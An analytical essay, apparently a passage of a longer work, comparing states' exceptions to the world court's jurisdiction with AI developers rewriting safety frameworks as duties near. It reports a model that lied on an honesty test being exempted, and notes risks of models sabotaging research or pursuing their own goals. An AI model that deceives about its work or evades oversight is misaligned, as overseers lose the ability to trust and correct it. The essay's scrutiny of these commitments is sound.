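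Canada's next exclusion protected a more aggressive law. Foreign fleets were fishing just outside Canada's 200-mile zone, in an area that members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) managed jointly. On 10 May 1994 the government introduced a bill to let its officers act against foreign vessels there. The same day, it excluded disputes over "conservation and management measures" that Canada took against vessels fishing in the NAFO area, and over the enforcement of those measures. The law took effect two days later.

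On 3 March 1995 Canada extended its rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels and banned them from catching Greenland halibut in the area for the rest of the year. Six days later, Canadian government vessels intercepted the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from the coast, according to the International Court of Justice's *Fisheries Jurisdiction Case (Spain v. Canada)* (1998). Canada arrested the master, took the ship to Newfoundland and confiscated part of the catch.

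Spain sued on 28 March, arguing that only Spain had authority over a Spanish ship on the high seas. The International Court of Justice dismissed the case by twelve votes to five in *Case concerning Fisheries Jurisdiction (Spain v. Canada)* (1998). The court read the exclusion "in a natural and reasonable way", taking account of what Canada had intended, and found that it covered the seizure. Whether the seizure was lawful did not matter at this stage. In a passage that Penny quotes, the judges accepted that states sometimes exclude a subject "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position or policy".

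Spain had also called the exclusion "automatic", the word Lauterpacht used for clauses that leave the decision to the government. The court replied, correctly, that it had "full freedom to interpret the text". The judges could decide for themselves whether the dispute concerned Canadian fishery measures in the NAFO area, whatever Canada thought. But Canada had chosen the words when it already knew what it was about to do, so the answer was hardly in doubt. An exclusion with objective wording can constrain its author as little as a self-judging one if the author may write it once it foresees the dispute.

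Several judges were uneasy. *A Heartfelt Commitment to the International Rule of Law?* (Barelli, 2023) recounts that Pieter Kooijmans of the Netherlands voted with the majority "with a heavy heart". Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria dissented, objecting that a state should not accept the court's jurisdiction over conduct it considers proper and refuse it over conduct that may be illegal. The court's president, Stephen Schwebel, answered that reservations would lose much of their purpose if they could cover only indisputably legal conduct. Schwebel seems right about the law, since no state has to accept the court's jurisdiction at all. But Bedjaoui's objection explains why such a promise is of so little use to other states, which most need a court in the disputes that the promisor expects to lose.

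Spain's side did get something by negotiation. In April 1995 the European Community and Canada agreed on stricter controls and a catch limit, and Canada promised to repeal the rule against Spanish and Portuguese vessels. Canada had called its exclusion "a temporary step", but it is still in force.

### France leaves, and the United States tries to

France withdrew its whole declaration in January 1974. Australia and New Zealand had sued France in 1973 over nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and that June the court had issued an interim order against it. France's declaration already excluded disputes about national defence, but the court can issue such orders before it decides whether an exclusion applies. Penny gives this as one reason France withdrew the declaration instead of adding further exclusions. The two pending cases continued, but no country could start a new one under the declaration.

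The United States had less freedom to leave, because its 1946 declaration required six months' notice. In early April 1984, American officials expected Nicaragua to sue over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April the Secretary of State, George Shultz, notified the UN that, with immediate effect and for two years, the declaration would not cover disputes with any Central American state or about events in Central America. Nicaragua sued on 9 April.

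In November 1984 the court held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised. The United States had made that promise voluntarily, but the court called the resulting obligation "inescapable". The judges added that a state is not free to change its solemn commitments "as it pleases". They based this on good faith, since states that file declarations must be able to expect one another to honour them.

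American lawyers had also relied on reciprocity. They argued that because Nicaragua's declaration set no notice period, Nicaragua could have withdrawn it at once, and the United States should have the same right. The court answered that reciprocity applies to the disputes a state accepts, not to the terms on which it may withdraw. It also doubted that Nicaragua could have withdrawn at once, because a declaration that does not mention withdrawal requires reasonable notice, and three days would not have been enough.

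The United States never invoked the Connally amendment in this case. It said it could have ended the case that way, but doing so would have meant calling the mining of another country's harbours a domestic matter. In October 1985 it announced that it was ending its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and this time it waited out the six-month notice period.

The judgment protected Nicaragua, but it also showed other governments that a notice period could work against them. Penny cites Vanda Lamm, who found a large increase since then in declarations that expressly allow immediate withdrawal. In 2016 the court confirmed that a state may reserve this right. In a 2019 count that Penny also cites, only sixteen declarations had express notice periods, most of them six months long.

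### Exclusions aimed at one opponent

Many members of the Commonwealth exclude disputes with one another from their declarations. Pakistan left the Commonwealth in 1972, and two years later India extended its exclusion to any state that "is or has been" a member. When Pakistan sued in 1999 over the destruction of one of its aircraft, it argued that India had added these words solely to exclude Pakistan. The court replied that the words applied to all present and former members and that, whatever India's reasons, the court was "bound to apply" the limit. Pakistan had rejoined by then, so the older wording would have covered it too. Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh of Jordan dissented, finding in India's text "a clear will of arbitrary exclusion".

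Britain copied the Indian phrase in 2004. Mauritius wanted to sue Britain over the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before granting it independence. To get around Britain's exclusion of disputes with Commonwealth members, Mauritius was considering leaving the Commonwealth. Britain heard of the plan and extended the exclusion to former members with immediate effect. According to Barelli, Britain had used a similar tactic against Saudi Arabia in the 1950s, after an arbitration between the two countries collapsed.

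In March 2002, two months before East Timor became independent, Australia excluded disputes over sea boundaries and the exploitation of disputed areas from binding international settlement. The two countries had overlapping claims to oil and gas under the sea between them. East Timor later used a conciliation procedure under the law of the sea convention that Australia could not opt out of, and the two signed a boundary treaty in 2018.

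In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by Australia, that Japan's Antarctic whaling programme broke the international whaling convention. In October 2015 Japan narrowed its declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, excluding disputes over research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea. Its whaling fleet sailed for the Antarctic again that December.

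None of these texts names its target, and a court could apply each one without asking the government's opinion. The dates make it harder to believe that the Australian and Japanese texts simply express a reasonable view about which subjects suit a court, as a reader who saw only the wording might think.

### Britain asks for six months' warning

A state that can amend its declaration with immediate effect can still be surprised by a suit. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands sued Britain and other nuclear powers for failing to pursue disarmament. Britain's declaration excluded suits by any state that had accepted the court's jurisdiction less than twelve months earlier. The Marshall Islands had accepted it exactly a year before suing, and Britain had not noticed the danger in time to amend its declaration.

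Britain told the court that it had not known of any dispute and that the Marshall Islands should have notified it of the claim before suing. The court rejected the argument about notice, because a plaintiff need not give notice unless one of the declarations requires it. But in October 2016 it dismissed the case, finding no proof that Britain knew, or must have known, that the Marshall Islands opposed its views. The judges split eight to eight, and the president cast the deciding vote.

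In February 2017 Britain added that requirement to its declaration. A state that wants to sue Britain must now give at least six months' written notice, describing the dispute and saying that it intends to sue if the two states cannot settle.

Britain also excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia and the United States) all accept the court's jurisdiction and take part in the same case. None of the four has a declaration in force. Any one of them can therefore keep such a dispute with Britain out of court by not taking part, much as one careless competitor can release Anthropic from its duty to match the others.

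### How Canada can remove any case

On 26 June 2023 Iran accepted the court's jurisdiction, but only for disputes about the immunity of states and their property. The next day it sued Canada, whose law removes that immunity in some cases of state-sponsored terrorism. Canada replaced its own declaration accepting jurisdiction on 28 August.

The text, which the International Court of Justice's *Canada* (2023) reproduces, accepts the court's jurisdiction on condition of reciprocity, until Canada gives notice to end it. It covers disputes that arise after 10 May 1994 and concern later events, with six exclusions:

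- (a) disputes that the parties have agreed to settle in some other way
- (b) disputes with other members of the Commonwealth
- (c) questions that international law leaves exclusively to Canada
- (d) disputes with a state that accepted the court only for that dispute, or less than twelve months before suing
- (e) disputes of which the other state has not warned Canada in writing, including of its intention to sue if they cannot settle, at least six months before suing
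- (f) disputes over Canadian conservation measures against vessels fishing in the NAFO area

A final paragraph lets Canada add, change or remove exclusions at any time, with effect from the moment it notifies the Secretary-General.

None of the six exclusions is self-judging. Even (c), on domestic matters, depends on international law, not on Canada's opinion. Penny shows that (e) and the final paragraph together still give Canada a veto. Canada could use it, for example, if Denmark wanted to sue over a new Canadian rule on Arctic shipping.

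1. On 1 March, Denmark sends Canada the written warning that (e) requires.
2. Denmark must now wait until 1 September. If it sues earlier, Canada can point to (e), and the court will dismiss the case.
3. On any day before 1 September, Canada can notify the Secretary-General that it excludes disputes about Arctic shipping. The exclusion applies at once.
4. On 1 September, Denmark sues. The court compares the declarations in force that day, finds that Canada's does not cover Arctic shipping, and dismisses the case.

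Denmark cannot avoid this by skipping the warning, because (e) would then exclude the case. Portugal filed before the other state could change or withdraw its promise, but Denmark cannot do the same, because it has to warn Canada six months before filing. The case can go ahead only if Canada chooses to leave its promise in place.

A court might refuse to allow this. The Swiss scholar Robert Kolb thinks a power to evade the court at will violates its Statute. But to refuse, the court would have to override the text of the declaration and its own 2016 statement that states may reserve the right to withdraw immediately. Barelli thinks even a "courageous Court" would probably require no more than six months' notice for a change. Canada or Britain could still escape by acting as soon as the warning arrived. If the court instead ruled the whole declaration void, Canada would be free of the case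 anyway.

The 2023 declaration is still better for Denmark than no declaration. If Canada had none and did nothing, Denmark would have no case under the optional clause. Under the 2023 declaration, Denmark's case goes ahead unless the Canadian government takes a public step to stop it, which it may be embarrassed to do. Denmark could also sue and ask for an interim order before the court had ruled on the exclusion, though it might not get one. These advantages are small. Canada changed its declaration in 1994 to protect conduct of doubtful legality and suffered no obvious lasting harm, and Penny found little criticism of the 2023 change.

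Only Spain, Yugoslavia and Iran sued Canada under its declarations between 1930 and 2023. Nobody knows how many other states would have sued if the exclusions had been narrower.

### Comparing the warning with the notice period

Whether a state can escape a case depends on two lengths of time. Let *w* be the time between the day it learns that another state intends to sue and the day that state can file, and let *n* be its own notice period. If it reacts at once, its change takes effect after *n*, so it escapes if

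*n* < *w*.

A plaintiff benefits from a short *w* and a long *n*. It can shorten *w* by keeping its plans secret, but it gets a long *n* only if the defendant promised one in advance.

| Declaration | Warning, *w* | Notice period, *n* | Can the state escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April 1984 | Probably days or weeks | Six months | No |
| Portugal, 1955 | None guaranteed | None | Only if it sees the case coming |
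| Britain since 2017, Canada since 2023 | At least six months | None | Yes |
| Poland since January 2025 | At least six months | Six months | Only if it reacts almost at once or the plaintiff delays |

Latvia adopted the British combination in 2019, and Germany in October 2025. Poland also copied the six months' warning, but its own changes take effect only after six months. If Denmark warned Poland on 1 March that it might sue, and Poland announced a change on 15 March, the change would take effect on 15 September, two weeks after Denmark could sue.

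This comparison also explains why either clause does less harm alone. A state that doesn't require warning of a suit can lose to a plaintiff that keeps quiet, as Britain nearly did to the Marshall Islands. A state that requires warning but must give equally long notice of its own changes gains time to negotiate, but usually not enough to escape the suit.

### Do the states' reasons hold up?

Governments complain, with some justification, about being ambushed by states that have just joined the optional clause. A state without a declaration cannot be sued under the clause, but it can file one and sue another state the same day. Until then it has not faced the risk of being sued, which its opponent may have faced for decades. The court accepted this in 1957, when it told India that any state with a declaration must expect a newcomer to sue it on the day the newcomer joins.

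A twelve-month waiting period for newcomers, such as (d) in the Canadian declaration, resolves most of this complaint. Iran would have had to wait a year before suing, and during that year it could have been sued itself, though only on the narrow subject it had accepted. Canada could also have excluded Iran's case because Iran had accepted the court for that dispute alone. The risk of surprise suits by newcomers therefore cannot justify applying (e) to Denmark, which filed its present declaration in 1956 and has been open to suits ever since.

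Britain and Canada gave a different reason for the six months' warning. Sir Alan Duncan, a British minister, told parliament in 2017 that it would provide "an opportunity for diplomatic engagement". A Canadian official told a Senate committee in 2024 that it encouraged states to sit down and talk before going to court, but did not promise that Canada would leave its declaration unchanged in the meantime. Encouraging talks is a sensible aim, but it doesn't require the power to add an exclusion while they are going on, as the Polish declaration shows. That power may make talks less likely to succeed. A government that knows it can stop the case has less reason to compromise, and one that fears losing has a reason to amend its declaration before the six months run out, even if the talks are going well.

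A state may also object that its opponents can withdraw faster than it can. The United States made this objection about Nicaragua, and it is fair in principle, since a state with a six-month notice period can still be sued by a state that could itself withdraw immediately. Spain addressed this problem in 1990. It promises six months' notice of withdrawal, but if another state has a shorter notice period, Spain's withdrawal takes effect towards that state after the shorter period. Spain is therefore never bound for longer than its opponent.

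The veto has a drawback for Canada and Britain. By reciprocity, they will probably have to give six months' warning before suing another state, and a defendant that can amend its own declaration immediately could then remove their case in the same way. The British government said it was content with this. The drawback is small for Canada because it has never sued anyone under the optional clause.

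Penny recommends that Canada either withdraw its declaration, which would at least be candid, or give up the right to change it in response to a warning. Under the second option, Canada could still add exclusions at any time, but they would not apply to disputes of which the other state had already given notice. The terms in force when Denmark gave its warning on 1 March would then apply to its case, and Canada would keep its six months to negotiate.

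## How AI developers have rewritten their safety commitments

Canada can exclude a case only once it knows that another state plans to sue. An AI company runs the tests that trigger its own duties, so it often knows months ahead which duty is about to apply and can rewrite it. Nobody outside the company can hold it to the old text by filing a case first, as Portugal did to India.

### Who may change a framework, and how fast

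At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to list the changes in a change log and to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date," so the notice period can be zero. A state that can withdraw from a court's jurisdiction without notice can escape any case it foresees. Anthropic can likewise escape any duty it foresees by changing the policy, as long as its board can meet in time.

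The procedure still has some value, because the two executives cannot act alone and outsiders can use the log to compare the versions line by line. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

OpenAI is vaguer about future changes. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's framework as a "living document" that OpenAI expects to keep changing. OpenAI also plans to update its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, as "our processes and regulatory requirements change". Neither statement commits the company to giving any warning before a change. Updating a safety framework to fit the company's processes is also a little backwards, because the framework should control those processes. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to take away its leadership's power to overrule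 the Safety Advisory Group on releases.

The institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It advised the company to appoint an executive risk officer and accept independent audits. If outsiders cannot tell who has the authority to stop a release, they will also struggle to tell who must consent before the company loosens a rule.

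### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic deleted the promise that had opened its May 2025 policy, to hold back any potentially catastrophic model until it had adequate safeguards. It also deleted the policy's next threshold for automated research, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely, and the duty attached to it. Once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate ways in which a model with bad goals could do harm and explaining how it had dealt with them. This duty was close to applying when Anthropic deleted it. On 10 February Anthropic had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but warned that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that a model had crossed it.

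Anthropic had already done part of the work, although the dates look bad. When it launched the previous model, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the warning. The new policy also requires a wider risk report every three to six months, covering unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. These reports have drawn useful criticism. The first argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

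Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was its rivals. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She also quotes Karnofsky, who said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

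Any burdensome promise creates pressure to deny that it applies, so that pressure alone is no reason to drop one. But Anthropic also measured whether its own promise applied. Having someone else measure could have fixed this problem, but Anthropic fixed it mostly by reducing what the result would require it to do.

### Had the promise ever been unconditional?

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. That argument is too broad, because every company has this freedom, and by the same reasoning no safety framework has ever contained a promise. The footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was careless is a better argument, because it was part of the policy's text.

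However, Anthropic wrote in the introduction to the February version that it had previously committed to reducing its own risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Karnofsky was speaking for himself, not the company, and he conceded that moving away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause was the biggest change in the new version. It is perhaps fairest to say that Anthropic made an unconditional promise in the main text, qualified it in a footnote, and left readers to rely on the main text.

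GovAI saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise to pause and honor it, keep it but use the footnote to avoid pausing, or drop it and explain why. GovAI preferred the last, but thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and honoring it would have been a credible warning. If Anthropic instead reported that the risk was too high and went ahead anyway, neither would happen. GovAI was less worried than other critics, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and partly because the footnote had always made the promise conditional.

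It also named some promises that Anthropic could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released a model above a certain level. Another option was to keep the old duties for models already close to a threshold and drop them only for later ones, much as Penny proposed that Canada should keep its terms fixed for disputes it already has notice of.

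### Moving a threshold

A company can keep a duty but postpone it by changing the condition that triggers it. Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research three times in 2026.

| In force from | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher (a second, higher threshold covered dramatic acceleration) |
| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
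| April 2026 | Models that could replace all Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | The same replacement test, or progress at double both that expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI helped significantly |

The February change had the largest effect, because it removed the lower of two thresholds just as Anthropic was finding it hard to say that its models were below that threshold. Anthropic described the April change as mainly a clarification. Some readers had taken "two years of progress in one" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to achieve, but Anthropic said it had meant doubling the overall rate of progress.

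In July, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing AI progress should not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI's help. It decided this because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this case the gains from AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that models once improved ninefold a year without much help from AI, that a shortage of chips would now reduce this to fourfold, and that AI raises it to 20-fold. The company would have crossed the threshold under the April test, which required a 4² = 16-fold improvement, but not under the July test, which also requires 9² = 81-fold. Any pace of progress that meets the July test would also have met the April one, but not the other way round. Anthropic also made the test stricter in a second way: in April it was enough that the trend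 "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but since July this must seem likely.

The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR later thought the models might have crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily work out what result the April wording would have produced. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

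Anthropic soon reached the threshold even under the stricter test. On 6 November Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Four days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. Zinner reported that Anthropic had by then told investors it had noticed past accelerations of this kind only after they happened, which was a good reason to act on a forecast.

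In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, lowering it in one respect and raising it in another. Previously, the weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and now comparable damage is enough. But the model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, whereas before it only had to give a capable team significant help.

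### Deciding that a model falls outside the rule

A company can also keep a commitment's wording but narrow what it covers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

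That is a poor reason, because a coding model often works unsupervised on real computer systems, where a lie about what it has done may be more dangerous than one in a conversation. xAI's next model in Gallagher's account, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent and passed by one point. The Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of a threshold to the decision to release a model. A numerical threshold makes a breach easy to see, but xAI still decided which models the threshold applied to.

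Gallagher describes two similar cases from February 2026. In one, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity, which seemed to require safeguards under its framework against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the text unambiguous. On OpenAI's reading, the duty depends on an ability that the company cannot yet measure well, so the duty may never take effect.

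Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February the company released an updated reasoning mode, Deep Think, that scored 84.6 per cent on a puzzle benchmark where the underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 31.1. When asked about new tests, Google first said that the tests on Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. Google has not confirmed this, but the increase in the score looks material whichever model Deep Think was running on.

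### Turning a duty into a goal

Anthropic's old policy required it to reach a higher standard of security before it went ahead with models at the higher levels of danger. GovAI equates this standard with RAND Security Level 4, which would protect model weights from theft by states. Since February 2026, the standard has been only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic itself plans to fund "moonshot" research into security, which it lists as a goal in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes such goals as "not hard commitments".

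Anthropic has taken at least some of the goals seriously. By April it had launched the security projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. In February it also set a goal of building a system that would find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic was only moderately confident of doing so by 1 January 2027. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing the system with outsiders' findings between April and September.

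Unlike a duty, the goal would not have required Anthropic to delay a model if it had missed the January date. Anthropic would have admitted the miss publicly, which it thinks would reflect poorly on it. It says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it cannot reach it. The change in what companies promise also matters. A company can always launch a research project, but only security against theft by a foreign state protects the model weights, and the company may be unable to achieve that.

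### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute looked for this pattern across the industry. Its staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The Future of Life Institute published these results, among others:

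| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

The top four companies in the table are the ones that the institute says weakened or dropped their pledges to pause alone. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change. Anthropic's framework still got the best grade despite losing its central promise, and the institute praised its detail and its commitment to outside audits. The five lower-ranked companies had less to withdraw, and most had never published a framework.

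The institute is not neutral, since it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Four companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the questionnaire, and Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who let customers add their own safety controls. These issues affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new policies. Anthropic's old and new policies plainly support that finding.

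### Learning or evasion?

A change made just before a duty would apply is suspicious, but timing is weaker evidence against a company than against a state. Companies wrote these rules for models that did not yet exist. They tend to discover a rule's flaws when they first have to apply it, so honest corrections will also cluster just before a threshold.

Suppose that 80 per cent of evasive changes come in the last month before a duty would apply, and so do 50 per cent of honest ones. Somebody who began with even odds and saw a change in that month should put the chance of evasion at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent. Canada excluded fishery disputes on the very day that it introduced its fisheries bill, and a government rarely has an innocent reason to discover a flaw in its declaration that day. If only 5 per cent of honest changes were timed like that, the chance would be 94 per cent. (All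 these percentages are invented.)

More than the date is needed, then. A change looks like learning if it passes three checks:

1. The company can name something that it has found out since it wrote the old rule, about the danger or about how to measure it.
2. The reason would be just as good for a company whose models were nowhere near the threshold.
3. The old rule still governs the models that were near the threshold at the time of the change.

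On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights, part of a set of safeguards called ASL-3. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. The company now also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

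Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the filters than from theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. It expected the danger from models that automate research to come from sabotage inside the company, which requires no theft. The first argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief who publishes the weights also gives large numbers of people an unguarded model. None of these arguments depended on a recent discovery, so Anthropic could have made them when it defined the standard in October 2024. It had little need to rush the change unless its defences against insiders were not ready, in which case the change let it release the model on time.

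| Change | New finding? | Good reason far from the threshold? | Old rule kept for nearby models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: tests every six months, not three | Yes, the deadline led to rushed tests | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025: fewer insiders covered | No, an argument it could have made earlier | Mostly | No |
| xAI, August 2025: coding model exempt | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no promise to pause | About rivals and incentives, not the danger | Yes, for any company with careless rivals | No |
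| Anthropic, July 2026: stricter test for automated research | Yes, a case that the old wording handled badly | Yes | No |

The first change in the table, Anthropic's doubling of the interval between tests, is the clearest case of learning, although it followed a breach. When Anthropic made the change, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. xAI's exemption is the clearest case of evasion. Anthropic's February rewrite fails the first check, but the company was open about its competitive reasons, so the rewrite is better described as a retreat than as an evasion.

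None of the five changes passes the third check, the only one outsiders can verify without trusting the company's account of its reasons. Keeping the old rule for one more model can be burdensome, and some of that burden is unnecessary if the rule is mistaken. In July 2026 it would have burdened Anthropic very little, because the company could have reported its mid-July models against both the April and the July wording. Readers would then have known whether the change made any difference.

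## Did the exceptions weaken the court, and does the lesson apply to companies?

States have been adding exceptions to their acceptance of the world court's jurisdiction since 1921, a far longer record than the AI companies have. The share of states that accept its jurisdiction is now less than half what it was in 1934, but the dates do not fit very well with the exceptions having caused the decline.

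### How many states accept the court

*Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals* (Vermeer and Akande, 2019) traces the number of declarations from the 1930s to 2019. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the total to 75, according to *International Law in Brief*, a bulletin of the American Society of International Law. The last column of the table gives the share of all pairs of states in which both states have a declaration, regardless of any reservations.

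| Year | Declarations in force | States that could file one | Share of states (per cent) | Share of pairs (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 (previous court) | 42 | 49 | 86 | 73 |
| 1955 | 33 | 80 | 41 | 17 |
| 1979 | 45 | 155 | 29 | 8 |
| 1993 | 56 | 186 | 30 | 9 |
| 2009 | 67 | 192 | 35 | 12 |
| 2026 | 75 | 193 | 39 | 15 |

The share of states with declarations under the optional clause was presumably still about 30 per cent in the mid-1980s, when the United States and Israel ended theirs. It has risen since, but both states in a dispute need a declaration, so the clause covers only about one pair of states in seven.

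Most of these promises have exceptions. Penny finds at least one substantive reservation in 58 of 74 declarations. The 16 states without one form only 120 pairs, less than 1 per cent of all pairs of UN members. That figure understates how much the system covers, because many reservations are mild. The most common one, in 44 declarations, leaves a dispute to another settlement method that both sides have already agreed on. Sixteen declarations exclude military matters in some form, which is a bigger loss.

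Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still has a declaration. France and the United States withdrew theirs, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever filed one. In 1972 the People's Republic of China disowned the Nationalist government's declaration. Barelli writes that British ministers and diplomats often cite their country's acceptance as evidence of its commitment to international law. Sally Langrish, the government's legal adviser, did so again in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*. Penny doubts that the declaration still compels Britain to do anything, but the government still gets credit for having one.

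By December 2019, states had brought 111 cases that relied on the other side's advance consent, and 53 of them invoked the optional clause, sometimes together with a treaty. The clause's share of such cases fell from 52 per cent before 2000 to 40 per cent from 2000 on. Only one of the 13 most recent, all brought since 2016, used it. Some states still use it. Iran relied on it against Canada in 2023. Nicaragua then invoked both the optional clause and the Genocide Convention against Germany over arms for Israel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. In September 2026 Germany told the judges that they had no jurisdiction, AFP reported in *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

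### Did exceptions spread and hollow out the system?

A state that sees other states keep a useful escape clause may copy it into its own declaration, which the legal scholar J. G. Merrills called "erosion by imitation". Vermeer and Akande found many examples of this. Latvia's 2019 declaration copied Germany's exclusion of military deployments and Britain's six months' warning. After the Marshall Islands sued over nuclear weapons, Pakistan excluded everything related to its national security, and India added a similar exclusion two years later.

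But one of the loosest exceptions became rare while another became normal. By 2019 only five declarations still had a self-judging clause about domestic matters, and no state had written a new one since 1972. Of the 73 declarations that Vermeer and Akande classified, 41 reserved the right to withdraw at once, including 21 of the 25 filed since 2000.

Reciprocity probably explains much of the difference. A state with a self-judging clause gives the same veto to every state it sues, as France discovered when it sued Norway. But a state's right to withdraw at once does not give its opponents the same right, because the court decided in 1984 that reciprocity does not cover the terms of withdrawal. A state that promises six months' notice is therefore at a disadvantage against one that promises none, and has a reason to copy the looser term. Exceptions seem to have spread most easily where they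 did little harm to the states that adopted them. That would also explain the military exclusions, since a government that fears being sued over a war rarely plans to sue another state over one.

Copying has also helped the court. Poland filed a declaration in 1990, and other formerly communist states followed. Of the 23 states in the UN's Eastern European group, none had a declaration during the Cold War, and nine had one by 2019.

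### Or were states never willing to be bound?

The optional clause was a compromise with reluctant governments. Small and middle-sized countries had wanted the court to have compulsory jurisdiction over all states, but the great powers refused. The League of Nations then encouraged reservations in the hope that more states would join, and participation peaked in 1934. If governments were unwilling from the start, the exceptions may have brought in some that would otherwise have stayed out.

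The Revised General Act of 1949, a stricter treaty, offers a rough test. Like the optional clause, it gives the court jurisdiction over legal disputes in general, but it permits only three kinds of reservation. It has eight parties, compared with 75 states that have declarations under the optional clause. None of the eight has made a reservation, and nobody has joined since 1991. Seven of them also have optional clause declarations, so the strict text attracted mostly states already willing to accept the court's jurisdiction. The test is not entirely fair, because a state that has filed a declaration gains little by joining a second system, but the difference in numbers is still large.

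The law of the sea suggests that governments will accept more than this. By 2019 the UN's 1982 convention had 168 parties, all subject to its system for settling disputes. The convention automatically exempts some disputes over fishing and research, and a state can exclude three more kinds, including disputes over sea boundaries and military activities. It allows no other reservations to the system. Only 42 parties had excluded any of the three kinds, although China, Russia and France had excluded all of them. Governments evidently accept binding settlement with a closed list of exceptions when it is part of a treaty they want. But when Australia proposed a closed list for the optional clause in 1945, the other governments rejected it.

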